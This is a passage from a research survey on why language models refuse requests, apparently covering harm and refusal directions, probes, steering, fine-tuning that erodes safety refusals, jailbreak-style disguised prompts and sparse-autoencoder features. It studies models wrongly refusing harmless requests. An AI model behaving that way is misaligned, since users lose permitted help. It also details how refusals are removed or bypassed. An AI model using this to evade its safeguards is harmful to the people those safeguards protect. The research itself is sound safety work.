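|---|---|---|---|
| To make a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| To make a bomb | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

Adding the harmfulness direction changed answers on harmless requests from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left them at "No". Adding the harmfulness direction also makes models refuse ordinary requests, so it can't simply be pushing them towards agreement.

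The effect of the refusal direction is less clear from harmless requests alone, because the answer would also stay at "No" if the direction did nothing. The bomb example is more informative because adding the refusal direction changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No", which denies that the request could cause harm. If the direction carried a judgment of harm, it should have reinforced "Certainly". This suggests that the refusal direction can push a model towards negative words even when they contradict its assessment of the request.

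The test counts against late misjudgment as a general explanation, but it doesn't examine the wrongly refused requests directly. Researchers could ask a model the same question about each harmless request it refuses. They could also subtract the harmfulness direction from the model's activations at the last token of those requests. If the model already interprets the requests correctly, the subtraction should prevent few refusals.

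In an online discussion of the work, one reader objected that answering "No" is not the same as declining to answer, so steering along the refusal direction had not produced a true refusal in the test. The reader therefore doubted the direction's name. The researchers replied that the name describes what the direction usually does, and that the direction mostly encodes a signal to output refusal words. They expected that without the two fixed answers, the steered model would decline in some cases and answer with something like "No" in others.

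This objection affects the direction's name more than its contrast with harmfulness. But the direction probably does more than select stock words, as Arditi and colleagues' ablation test suggested.

### Tests on newer models

The steering result has not held equally well in every model. Reblitz-Richardson (2026) repeated the inversion test in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*. Adding the harmfulness direction flipped 33% of replies in Qwen2.5 14B and 23% in Llama 3.1 8B, but the Llama result failed a control that compared the harmfulness direction with random directions of the same length. In that control, the harmfulness direction flipped none of Llama's replies and pushed them towards judging requests safe.

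In another experiment, Reblitz-Richardson measured how much of the refusal signal depends on the harmfulness direction. He swapped activations near the end of the template between matched requests that lead to opposite moral judgments, then measured the movement along the refusal direction. Swapping only the component along the harmfulness direction reproduced 33% of the full effect in OLMo 3 7B, 38% in Qwen2.5 7B and 59% in Llama 3.1 8B.

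A good part of the refusal signal therefore seems to come from something else. It could be aspects of harm that a single direction misses, or properties such as alarming wording, which would fit the idea that training gave the wrong features too much weight. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities. It also used few pairs (42 for OLMo and 19 for Qwen), and movement along the refusal direction is not the same as a refusal.

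Reasoning models can reconsider a request after reading it. Reblitz-Richardson inserted the beginning of an incriminating analysis into the reasoning of GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, for seven benign requests, and the model refused all seven. A reasoning model can thus misjudge a request after the template's last token, so readings taken at the end of the request may miss the cause of some false refusals.

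### Separation by position and by layer

The low cosine between the harmfulness and refusal directions is weaker evidence than the steering test, because the directions come from different token positions. In GPT-OSS, the harmfulness direction at the request's last token and the refusal direction at a later token had a cosine of 0.16. When Reblitz-Richardson computed both directions at the request's last token, the cosine was 0.977. That value is partly an artefact of overlap between the groups of prompts used to compute the two directions, but the comparison shows how much the choice of position and prompts can affect the cosine.

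The angle between the harmfulness and refusal directions also changes with depth. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) computed a harmfulness direction at the request's last token and a refusal direction at the template's last token, using the same 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts for both. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two directions were most similar around layer 12 and diverged most between layers 20 and 28. Position alone can't easily explain the divergence, because the token positions were the same at every layer. In *Knowing without Acting*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) likewise describe separate directions for recognising harm and for refusing, which are entangled in early layers and nearly independent in deep ones.

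*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found that when a multilingual model refuses, its states change in a direction that has a cosine of at most 0.10 with the harmfulness direction in every layer. Refused and answered requests differed only weakly along the harmfulness direction, with the largest difference at layer 9, while the change that accompanied refusal kept growing into the late layers. The model could therefore make a mistake in the late layers without a shift along the harmfulness direction, though these measurements don't show that this usually happens.

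### Latent Guard

Zhao and colleagues used their finding to build a detector called Latent Guard. It classifies a request by whether the model's internal state for that request is closer to the harmful or the harmless group, regardless of whether the model refuses. Overall, Latent Guard performed about as well as the classifier Llama Guard 3 8B or better, and it was especially good at recognising harmless requests that the chat model had wrongly refused.

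Latent Guard's success on those requests is useful in practice, but it adds little independent evidence about the cause of over-refusal, because it relies on the same grouping that had already placed refused harmless requests with answered harmless ones. Like the probes, it may also respond partly to wording. A test on matched prompts from new sources would be more convincing.

Latent Guard also misses some harmful requests. With Qwen2, it correctly classified 75% of harmful prompts that used persuasion to get past the model's refusal training, far above the 17.8% for Llama Guard 3. A developer who let Latent Guard override refusals would have to check how many correct refusals it also overturned.

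### Safety instructions in the prompt

Gupta and Tanwisuth showed that system prompts can change how readily a model refuses, and developers often use these prompts to give safety instructions. In *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*, Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024) tested whether such instructions help models recognise harmful queries or only make them refuse more readily.

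The researchers had GPT-3.5 write pairs of "How to" questions that shared a verb, such as how to capture someone against their will and how to capture precious moments with a camera. The final set contained 100 harmful and 100 harmless questions, averaging 14.0 and 13.8 tokens. Matching the verb, format and length removed several cues that make AdvBench and Alpaca easy to separate.

The researchers gave these questions to eight chat models with about 7 billion parameters, both without safety instructions and with each of three versions of them. They recorded the top layer's state at the last input token and mapped the states along the two directions in which they varied most. Without safety instructions, a straight line could largely separate the states for harmful questions from those for harmless ones. Adding the instructions moved both groups in similar directions, usually towards states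 in which the models refused more often, but did not noticeably improve the separation.

The table gives results for six of the models with Llama 2's official safety instructions. The researchers sampled 20 answers to each question.

| Model | Harmful questions answered: no instructions (%) | Harmful questions answered: with instructions (%) | Harmless questions refused: no instructions (%) | Harmless questions refused: with instructions (%) |
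|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 21 |
| Code Llama | 4 | 1 | 6 | 20 |
| Vicuna 1.5 | 21 | 5 | 1 | 8 |
| Orca 2 | 54 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Mistral 0.1 | 65 | 20 | 0 | 5 |
| OpenChat 3.5 | 67 | 12 | 0 | 2 |

Llama 2 and Code Llama had already had extensive safety training, so the instructions could add little and mainly made them refuse more harmless questions. Vicuna shows the shift in threshold more clearly. By the signal detection formulas, its sensitivity d′ stayed at about 3.1 while its criterion c fell from about 0.8 to −0.1. The other two versions of the instructions gave d′ values of about 3.3 and 3.6, but with only 100 questions in each group, these differences depend on a few answers.

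The experiment can't show whether the instructions also changed how the model interpreted each question, because Zheng and colleagues read only the top layer at the template's last token. The state there would move towards refusal whether or not the interpretation changed. They had also discarded pairs whose harmless question GPT-3.5 refused, which probably removed many of the most ambiguous ones.

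Their proposed remedy replaces the written instructions with trainable vectors while leaving the model's weights unchanged. Training adjusts these vectors to move harmful questions along the refusal direction and harmless ones against it. For a question x, the change in the refusal score is

Δf(x) = w · [g(x, new) − g(x, initial)],

where g is the state reduced to a few dimensions, with the new or initial instructions, and w is the refusal direction. Training makes Δf positive for harmful questions and negative for harmless ones. Starting from Llama 2's safety instructions, this reduced compliance on AdvBench from 10.3% to 1.4%. Unlike a threshold shift, it moves the two groups in opposite directions, which is possible only because the model's states already distinguish them.

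### Chat models and the effect of training

Zhao and colleagues studied only chat models, because those are the models people use, so their results help locate over-refusal in a finished model but don't show what refusal training changed. The base model may already have interpreted the wrongly refused requests as harmless, and training may have added a faulty connection to refusal. Training could instead have improved the model's interpretation of these requests, or made them look slightly more harmful without moving them into the harmful group. Zhao and colleagues leave open whether safety training teaches mainly surface behaviour or a deeper understanding of harm.

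Comparisons with base models give some support to the first account, in which training mainly adds the connection. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) found that probes could already read harmfulness from base models, while the MLPs of chat models pushed the residual stream towards refusal more strongly and more selectively on harmful prompts. In OLMo 3, Reblitz-Richardson found a cosine similarity of 0.155 between the base model's refusal direction and the chat model's. Directions for moral content changed much less, with a cosine similarity of 0.757 after supervised fine-tuning, and probes could still read that content perfectly.

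These results also fit Cao and colleagues' finding that harmfulness can still be decoded when further fine-tuning weakens refusal. But none of them shows that when a chat model wrongly refuses a prompt, its base model interprets that prompt as harmless. Tsatsos's base-model probes flagged many of OR-Bench's hard harmless prompts as harmful, and some direct studies of wrongly refused prompts also point to an early misreading. Applying a frozen base-model probe at the last token of each wrongly refused request would test more directly whether the base model interprets it as harmless.

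### Correcting the step from judgment to answer

If a model wrongly refuses a request that it represents as harmless at the request's last token, the natural fix is to make the answer depend more closely on that representation. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) draws the same distinction between models with an intact representation of harm, which need a change in how they use it, and models with a degraded one, which need more or better safety data.

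Developers could start by running a detector like Latent Guard on harmless requests that their model refuses. Requests that it rates as clearly harmless, based on the reading at the end of the request, are good candidates for training that changes only the response. For requests that it rates as harmful, developers would need contrasting examples that teach the model to distinguish them from truly harmful ones.

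Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions vary more between kinds of harm than refusal directions do. Correcting a general tendency to refuse could therefore help across many subjects, while correcting how a model represents harm might require examples from each subject.

Chua and colleagues train the two steps together. At selected late layers, their method measures p(harm), the cosine between the state at the request's last token and the harmfulness direction, and p(refusal), the cosine between the state at the template's last token and the refusal direction. For a harmless prompt, the training loss is

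L = max(0, p(harm)) + max(0, p(refusal)).

For a benign prompt, the loss is zero only when neither cosine is positive. For a harmful prompt, another loss pushes both cosines above a chosen margin. Similar losses apply while the model writes its answer, and a further term keeps its answers to benign prompts close to those of the original model. The trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B resisted attacks better than the original chat models and refused fewer harmless prompts.

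This is encouraging evidence for linking refusal to recognised harm, but it doesn't show that the original fault was only in that link. The loss for harmless prompts also pushes their states at the end of the request away from the harmfulness direction, so the method may have changed how the model interprets those prompts. An experiment could train one version with only the p(refusal) term and another with only the p(harm) term, then test both on the same wrongly refused prompts to see which correction they needed.

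## Fine-tuning that weakens refusal

Fine-tuning a chat model on ordinary data, such as general instructions or programming exercises, can make it comply with harmful requests that it used to refuse. If the model still represents those requests internally as harmful, then refusal and the representation of harm are at least partly separable, which makes it more plausible that refusal training could also change one without the other. If that representation weakens along with refusal, the two may be a single mechanism.

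### Eight chat models and 138 fine-tuned versions

Llama 3.1 8B refuses to explain how to rob a bank. Cao and colleagues fine-tuned it separately on two datasets, neither of which contains anything suggesting that robbing banks is acceptable. After training on 1,600 examples from Alpaca, it began listing the steps. After the same amount of training on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it still refused.

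The study covers eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned each model three times on each of five datasets using LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small additions to them. This produced 120 versions. They also trained all the weights of two models on three of the datasets, which added 18 more.

A judge model then labelled each version's answers to 288 harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench. Refusal counted as weakened if harmful compliance rose by at least 10 percentage points, as it did in 84 of the 138 versions. Of these, 81 were trained on general or programming instructions (Alpaca, Dolly or Code-Alpaca), and the other three were versions of OLMo 2 13B trained on GSM8K. Medical exam questions, the fifth dataset, never weakened refusal by this measure.

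### Retention

For each original chat model, Cao and colleagues trained probes to separate harmful from harmless requests at every layer, both at the request's last token and at the template's last token. They froze these probes and applied them to the fine-tuned versions. Since AUROC was already close to 1, they also measured how far apart the two groups' scores were:

d′ = (mean harmful score − mean harmless score) / pooled standard deviation,

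retention = d′ after fine-tuning / d′ before fine-tuning.

This d′ has the same form as in signal detection theory, but it comes from probe scores, not refusal rates. A retention of 1 means the old probe separates the groups as well as before. The researchers took the median over layers in the second half of the network, leaving out the last few.

One version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on Alpaca complied with 59.0% of the harmful requests, up from 0.7%. Its retention, the ratio of the new d′ to the original, was 1.06 at the request's last token and 0.27 at the template's last token. A hypothetical original d′ of 12 at both positions would become 12.7 and 3.2, respectively. For two bell curves of equal width, AUROC is Φ(d′/√2), so a d′ of 3.2 gives an AUROC of about 0.99. The probe can therefore lose nearly three quarters of its separation and still rank almost every pair of requests correctly.

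### Readings at the two positions

At the request's last token, the frozen probes worked about as well on every fine-tuned version as on the original models. AUROC was at least 0.9987 and retention was between 0.97 and 1.13, even in a version of Ministral 8B that complied with 91.7% of the harmful requests. The states at this token moved, often by about half the distance between the harmful and harmless averages, but the harmful and harmless states remained separated.

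Median retention at the template's last token was 0.38 in the versions where refusal had weakened and 0.87 in those where it had held. Only the harmful requests had moved, towards the harmless side. The probe, at its original cutoff, now missed a median of 39% of harmful requests in the versions with weakened refusal.

Across all 138 versions, the rank correlation between retention at this token and the rise in harmful compliance was −0.87, compared with 0.16 at the request's last token. Retention is better for comparing versions of one model than for comparing different models. Five versions of Gemma 3 12B retained only 0.42 to 0.50 although compliance had risen by at most 8 points, while versions of Qwen3 32B retained 0.57 to 0.76 after rises of 11 to 20 points.

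In LoRA runs that ended with weakened refusal, the readings changed before most of the behaviour did. After 25 of the 200 training steps, median retention at the template's last token had fallen to 0.50, close to its final 0.45, but harmful compliance had risen by only 9 of its eventual 22 points. This order makes sense if a request has to drift some distance before the model stops refusing it, but Cao and colleagues don't claim that the drift causes the compliance.

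### Which harmful requests get through

The harmful requests that a model complied with had moved furthest toward the harmless end of the scale, on which the original model's harmless requests average 0 and its harmful ones average 1. Their median position at the template's last token was 0.39, compared with 0.62 for harmful requests that the model still refused. At the request's last token, the requests it complied with were still at 0.95.

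If fine-tuning had only raised the threshold t in the rule w·h(x) > t, the requests that got through should have been those closest to the threshold beforehand. The original model's scores at the template's last token predicted poorly which requests would get through, with median AUROCs between 0.45 and 0.68 across models. Scores from the fine-tuned versions predicted this much better, at 0.70 to 0.96. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have changed how strongly particular requests push the model towards refusal, which is closer to a change in the weights w. The probe's score is only a proxy for the real refusal score, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

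*DataShield* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar separation in Llama 3 8B. After the model was fine-tuned on harmless data, harmful prompts had barely moved along a harmfulness direction but much further along a compliance direction. The paper describes this as an increase in overall compliance. Cao and colleagues' results suggest a narrower change, since harmless requests did not move in their experiments.

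### Controls for the probe and the data

The next table shows median retention with different probes and test prompts. "Weakened" and "held" refer to what happened to refusal.

| Probe or test prompts | Request's last token: weakened | Request's last token: held | Template's last token: weakened | Template's last token: held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen linear probe | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.38 | 0.87 |
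| Refit linear probe | 1.03 | 1.02 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Frozen nonlinear probe | 1.02 | 1.01 | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| Pairs of equal length | 1.02 | 1.01 | 0.41 | 0.87 |
| XSTest pairs | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Requests from unseen sources | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Probe for request length | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.72 |

The last row is a control for general disruption. Cao and colleagues trained a probe to tell long requests from short ones. Length is unrelated to harm, but this probe also lost separation at the template's last token. Some loss there is unsurprising because fine-tuning teaches the model how to begin its answers. But the harmfulness probe retained more separation than the length probe where refusal held and less where refusal weakened, so general disruption doesn't explain the whole pattern.

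Refitting the probe raised retention from 0.38 to 0.67, so part of the lost separation had only moved to another direction. A linear probe could no longer detect the rest. The nonlinear probe also recovered some of the loss.

On XSTest, where safe and unsafe prompts share alarming words, retention at the template's last token fell much less. In the four Qwen3 models, the LoRA versions with weakened refusal had median retention of at least 0.94. XSTest's safe prompts may start partway towards the harmful side at this token, so that both groups shifted in the same direction and the gap between them changed little. That would mean fine-tuning had reduced false refusals along with correct ones. The results give only the separation between the two groups, so they can't confirm this.

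The probes did worse on sources they had not been trained on. Even in the original models, their AUROC was only 0.67 to 0.93 at separating new harmful requests from the harmless prompts in OR-Bench-Hard. The nearly perfect results on the main test set therefore depend partly on the probes using differences between its sources as a shortcut, and the reading at the request's last token is less robust than those results suggest.

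OR-Bench-Hard is weak evidence that models correctly interpret the prompts they wrongly refuse. In the original models, probes at the template's last token flagged 47% to 83% of these prompts as harmful, while probes at the request's last token flagged only 1% to 6%. But the request probes also flagged only 27% to 51% of the new harmful requests, compared with 97% to 99% for the template probes. Using the middle of each range, d′, which measures separation independently of a probe's cutoff, is roughly 1.5 at the request's last token and 1.7 at the template's. The two positions therefore separate these prompts from the harmful requests about equally well, and the difference in flagging comes mostly from where each probe's cutoff falls.

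### Late tokens and late layers

Every token passes through all of a model's layers, so a change at the template's last token can occur in earlier layers. Cao and colleagues found that versions with weakened and intact refusal began to diverge between 30% and 69% of the way through the network. The difference was visible by the halfway point in five of the eight models, although retention was lowest in the last third.

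Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, place the main change later. They took a version of Llama 3.1 8B that had received extra refusal training and fully fine-tuned it on 100 Alpaca examples. Its rate of unsafe answers to harmful requests rose from 0% to 59.6%. Part of the refusal signal evidently survived, since the logit lens still showed refusal words gaining strength through the middle and late layers, but compliance words rose earlier and ended up stronger.

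They then copied the original model's final-layer state at the template's last token into the fine-tuned model. This restored 96.9% of the original margin between refusal and compliance words, and they concluded that the final layer was the main cause of the change. The conclusion doesn't follow, because the model computes its first word directly from this state, which includes the effects of every earlier layer. Copying it would therefore give nearly the same result wherever the change began.

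### Fine-tuning on harmful examples

Training on harmful requests paired with compliant answers is a harsher test because it directly teaches the model to comply. Zhao and colleagues found that such training barely changes the harmfulness reading at the end of the request. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) examined the last token before the answer in six chat models, after training with 100 harmful examples had removed nearly all their refusals.

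The harmful and harmless test prompts came from the same collection, which made shortcuts less useful. Frozen probes had AUROCs between 0.750 and 0.995 and beat a classifier based on wording in 67 of 72 tests. But at their original cutoffs, the probes were at most 60% accurate in 49 of those tests, because the scores had moved past the cutoff. Resetting the cutoff with harmless prompts alone recovered part of the accuracy. Similarly, Cao and colleagues found that the ranking of requests at the same position mostly survived, but their distance from the cutoff changed.

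Lee and colleagues also trained new probes on three base models and their chat versions, giving both the same input tokens. The probes' AUROC was 0.907 to 0.944 in the base models and 0.946 to 0.976 in the chat models. Most of the separation that remained after fine-tuning therefore probably came from pretraining.

Their patching experiment provides evidence of a change around the middle of the network. They copied the original model's state at one layer into the fine-tuned model, at every token of the prompt and answer. In one set of runs with Llama 3.1 8B, refusals returned when they copied layer 15 of 32 or a later one, so the fine-tuned upper layers could still produce a refusal if they received the right input. But when the researchers froze the lower layers and repeated the training, changes in the upper layers alone removed refusal, so fine-tuning can evidently break refusal in more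 than one place.

The effect on false refusals is less clear. In 12 runs with three of the models, the average refusal rate fell from 95.5% to 1.0% on AdvBench and from 3.5% to zero on XSTest's safe prompts. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) trained five models on 300 harmful examples and found the opposite effect on false refusals. The average refusal rate on XSTest's safe prompts rose from 4.3% to 59.0%, although the models complied with most harmful requests. Newly trained probes still separated harmful from harmless requests in the three models where the researchers tested this, with AUROCs above 0.97 in the late layers.

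Both studies include Llama 3.1 8B, so the choice of model can't explain the conflict between their results. In Tian and colleagues' experiment, the model's false refusals rose from 6.8% to 62.7%, while it gave harmful answers to 97.0% of the cybersecurity requests from HarmBench. A threshold change alone can't make a model refuse harmless requests more often than harmful ones if it scores the harmful ones as more harmful. Tian and colleagues trained for longer and changed more parts of the model than Lee and colleagues did. They also used a judge model to count refusals, while Lee and colleagues searched for set phrases. None of these differences obviously explains why training only on compliant answers would produce so many refusals. A model that has lost its correct refusals may therefore still have false ones.

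### Audio models

In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026) fine-tuned three models that answer spoken questions. In these models, an encoder turns sound into features that a language model processes. They trained the language model but kept the encoder frozen. Fine-tuning on harmless recordings was enough to weaken refusal, and in the worst case the share of AdvBench requests that got harmful answers rose from 4.6% to 87.1%.

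In two of the models, Roh and colleagues measured how far harmful requests lay along a refusal direction. After fine-tuning, this distance dropped sharply in the late layers. In one version of Audio Flamingo 3, it fell from about 186 to about 8 at layer 26, while harmful answers rose from 7.7% to 32.1%. They concluded that the models still detected harm but had stopped refusing.

Their evidence that the models still detect harm is weak. Freezing the encoder ensures that the language model receives the same features as before, but the model may no longer interpret them as harmful. A harmfulness probe inside the language model would test this more directly. Somewhat better evidence is that a system prompt telling the models to refuse harmful requests reduced harmful answers on AdvBench to at most 0.6%. This suggests that the models could still recognise harm, though a model that refused everything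 under that prompt would get the same result.

Roh and colleagues contrast this with text models, in which they say fine-tuning overwrites both detection and refusal. They did not test this claim themselves, but cite two earlier works. According to Cao and colleagues, one, by Qi and colleagues, suggested forgetting as a possible cause but did not test it. The other, by He and colleagues, is about which harmless training examples do the most damage. Cao and colleagues' 138 versions are much stronger evidence, and they contradict the claim, at least for plainly harmful and plainly harmless requests.

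### From losing refusal to learning it

Even if fine-tuning can remove refusal without changing how a model reads harm, refusal training may have changed that reading when it added refusal. A frozen probe fitted on a chat model can only detect changes made to the model after that point. Suppose refusal training had raised the Python question's harm score from 0.2 to 0.5. If later fine-tuning weakened refusal and left the score at 0.5, the probe would register no change, even though refusal training had distorted the interpretation.

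Fine-tuning on Alpaca examples also puts little pressure on a model to change how it represents harm, whereas refusal training rewards it for telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Lee and colleagues' comparison with base models partly fills this gap, but neither it nor Tsatsos's frozen probes track the individual prompts that chat models wrongly refuse.

Cao and colleagues' main test set has the same limitation. Its harmless requests come from Dolly and Alpaca, and chat models rarely refuse such requests, so the stable readings at the request's last token provide little evidence about ambiguous prompts.

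The model may also not use the harmfulness information that survives fine-tuning. One could check this by adding the harmfulness direction at the request's last token in a model with weakened refusal. If the model refused harmful requests again, it would still be able to act on that signal. If it did not, fine-tuning might have broken the connection between that information and refusal, or refusal might never have depended on the information at that position.

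### Relaxing refusal on harmless prompts

These results suggest that developers can make a model refuse less without damaging its ability to recognise clearly harmful requests. Ordinary fine-tuning is a poor way to do this because it also weakens correct refusals. In the seven models other than the mixture-of-experts model, LoRA training on the three instruction datasets raised compliance with harmful requests by medians of 15 to 22 points. A better method would move wrongly refused prompts towards the harmless side at the template's last token and leave harmful requests where they are. Cao and colleagues' frozen probes could help check whether a method does this.

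Restoring correct refusals may be fairly easy. Guo and colleagues needed only ten safety examples to bring the rate of harmful answers back to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples. Those safety examples might also bring back false refusals, so developers would have to measure these as well as harmful answers.

Lee and colleagues measured refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts after removing the two largest components of the weight change caused by harmful fine-tuning. Refusals on AdvBench returned to 94.0%, and false refusals on XSTest were only 0.8%, compared with 3.5% in the original models. But refusals on HarmBench recovered to only 81.3%, below the original models' 88.2%. Using the HarmBench and XSTest rates, d′ rose from about 3.0 to 3.3 and c from 0.3 to 0.8, so most of the improvement on harmless prompts came from a higher threshold for refusing.

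If ordinary fine-tuning removes false refusals before correct ones, developers might also stop it early. Testing Cao and colleagues' early checkpoints on wrongly refused prompts would show whether false refusals disappear first.

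## Sparse features behind harm recognition and refusal

Refusal directions can mix signals for harm, alarming wording and the decision to refuse, so researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to separate these signals. If they find distinct features for recognising harm and for refusing, they can examine how the two connect and whether the base model already had them.

### From activations to features

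An SAE approximates an activation vector h as a sum of contributions from features:

h = Σ f(j) d(j) + b + ε.

Here d(j) is a fixed vector for feature j, f(j) is how active the feature is on this input, and b is a constant. The reconstruction error ε is the part of h that the SAE misses. A dictionary often holds tens of thousands of features, but only a hundred or so are active at any one token. Researchers label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most, or have a language model do this.

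To find out what a feature does, researchers multiply f(j) by a constant while the model runs and see how the model's behaviour changes. A constant of zero removes the feature's contribution. If h is (5, 1) and the feature contributes 3 × (1, 0), removing that contribution leaves (2, 1). Ablating the whole direction (1, 0) would instead leave (0, 1).

A feature's label does not always predict how the feature affects the model's output. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) describes a feature associated with words like "Sorry" and "Oops" that fired on 97% of refusals. But adding its vector at high strength never made the model open with either word, and a different feature controlled how refusals began.

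### From specific dangers to a harmful request

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced refusals in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. Using a method related to the SAE, they replaced the model's MLP neurons with 30 million sparse features so they could estimate how features in one layer activate features in later ones.

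For the question "How do I make a bomb?", features for bombs combined with the word "make" to activate features for making a bomb, which then activated features for requests about dangerous weapons. Together with features for user-assistant dialogue, these activated a group of features for harmful requests and refusals. That group promoted "I", the usual first word of the model's refusals.

The researchers found a similar pattern when they estimated connections between features across prompts. Features for particular dangers, such as backdoors in hacking, fired mostly on text resembling pretraining data. These features fed into more general ones that fired on many kinds of harmful requests, typically in conversations with an assistant. The general features then fed into refusal features deeper in the model. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learns about separate kinds of harm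 in pretraining and that fine-tuning then combines them into general "harmful request" features.

If this is right, refusal training adds an intermediate judgment as well as changing the output. In the rule w·h(x) > t, the state h would gain a new number, computed in the middle layers from older ones. The model could still represent "kill" in the Python question as ending a program, yet compute too high a value for the new number. A harmful-request feature might fire at the word "kill", before the model has processed the words "Python process", and later positions could still use it. Lindsey and colleagues did not test such a prompt.

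One experiment by Lindsey and colleagues suggests that an alarming word is not always enough to trigger a refusal. A jailbreak prompt made Claude spell "BOMB" from the initials of other words and start answering before it recognised the request. When the researchers strongly activated a "make a bomb" feature at that word, the harmful-request features became active and the model could refuse immediately. Activating features for the word "bomb" in general raised the probability of refusal to only 6%. In this example, the model needed to represent a request to make a bomb, not just the word, which is evidence against the simplest form of lexical overfitting. But the researchers estimate that their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and the examples they publish are successes.

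The claim about fine-tuning is also a hypothesis, based partly on the observation that dictionaries trained only on pretraining data contained very few refusal features. That scarcity could reflect the data more than the model. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, trained two SAEs on the chat version of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, one with web text and one with conversations. The web-text SAE needed more than 32 features to approximate the refusal direction better than a single feature from the conversation SAE did. The most relevant web-text feature fired around words like "bomb", while the best conversation feature fired mostly at the end of harmful requests.

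The text used to train the SAE mattered even more than the model the activations came from. An SAE trained on the base model's activations for conversations captured the chat model's refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model's activations for web text. An SAE trained on pretraining data would therefore probably contain few refusal features even if the model had them. The result is also weak evidence that the base model already represents something similar to the refusal direction when it reads conversations.

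### Harm features and refusal features in open models

Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, tested the link from harm to refusal in the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each of seven kinds of harmful request, they selected features whose vectors lay close to the refusal direction, then kept the 20 with the largest estimated effect on the first word of the answer. They called the features common to all seven sets refusal features (7 in Gemma and 10 in Llama) and the rest harm features.

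Suppressing the harm features reduced the refusal features' activation by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama. Suppressing random feature sets a hundred times as large reduced it by only 5% and 19%. The probability of "I" as the first word fell by 0.71 in Gemma and 0.37 in Llama, so the harm features clearly influence refusal. But about half the refusal features' activation remained, even though the researchers multiplied the harm features by −3. The rest may come from harm features that the search missed or from other properties of the prompt, such as its wording.

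This experiment doesn't test whether training added a general judgment of harm. A feature that fired on every kind of harmful request would count as a refusal feature in Yeo and colleagues' classification, even if it represented harm. Their refusal set could therefore contain both the judgment that a request is harmful and the decision to refuse it.

They also compared disguised harmful requests with their plain versions. When the disguise made the model comply, the refusal features were 73% weaker in Gemma and 40% weaker in Llama than on the plain version. The harm features were 49% weaker in Gemma and 10% weaker in Llama. Llama apparently still represented most of the harm but did not refuse, while Gemma's representation of harm weakened as well. The two models can therefore fail on similar requests for partly different reasons.

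Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, searched the same two models more widely. For each of 861 harmful prompts, they looked for a small set of features whose removal would make the model comply. They found one for 70% of the prompts in Llama and 33% in Gemma. Together, these sets contained 110 different features in Llama and 2,538 in Gemma. Removing the same number of randomly chosen active features almost never made the model comply.

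Many of the features the researchers had to remove were already inactive. When they left these features alone, the number of successful prompts fell from roughly 600 to 372 in Llama and from roughly 280 to 103 in Gemma. They concluded that some features act as backups that switch on when others are removed.

The evidence for backups is less convincing in Llama. In that model, 74% of the backups switched on at system tokens, nearly always at the token that marks the beginning of the text, while in Gemma they appeared at a wider range of tokens. The beginning-of-text token comes before the request, so it can't contain any information about the request. Yeo and colleagues excluded this token from their analysis because its activations are abnormally large. The Llama backups may therefore be a side effect of the intervention rather than a second route from harm to refusal.

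Prakash and colleagues then searched for additional features that interact with the original ones. In Llama, removing only these additional features made the model comply with 330 of the 372 prompts. It also switched off an average of 12% of the original features and weakened the remaining ones by 81%. In Gemma, removing the additional features had little effect, but removing the original ones switched off all the additional ones. The order in which features influence each other may therefore differ between models, so a repair that works on one could fail on another.

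The features were also hard to name. Most had labels about programming or punctuation. Three people used each feature's label and the texts that activated it to assign the feature to a category of harm. Their answers matched the categories on which the features fired only 13.4% of the time. Developers looking for a model's violence feature could easily choose the wrong one.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

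Models also refuse requests for reasons other than harm, for example because a question lacks necessary information or assumes the model has a body. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal in chat versions of Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. Six concerned safety or policy, four concerned the model's limits or unclear requests, and one was over-refusal, represented by XSTest.

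Each kind had its own refusal direction. In Gemma, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were close to perpendicular, but adding any of them had almost the same effect. The researchers tested the directions on 200 prompts, chosen so that each model without steering refused half of the harmful ones and half of the harmless ones. With steering, Gemma refused 92% to 100% of the harmful prompts and 93% to 100% of the harmless ones, depending on the direction.

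At such strengths, any direction that causes refusal will look much the same. But Joad and colleagues report that correct and false refusals also rose together at weaker settings. The directions differed mainly in how they made the model refuse. One made it stress that it wasn't human, another made it say it didn't understand, and others led to warnings about illegality or harm.

To explain this, the researchers used SAEs to find the ten features most associated with each kind of refusal in Gemma and Llama. A few features recurred across kinds of refusal, while many others appeared in only one or a few and matched particular subjects or styles. Steering with the average of the ten features' vectors mostly gave the same trade-off as before. Among the exceptions, steering with the features for requests to assist crime made Llama refuse 98% of the harmless prompts but only 59% of the harmful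 ones. Steering with some features can evidently make a model worse at telling harmful from harmless prompts, as well as more likely to refuse.

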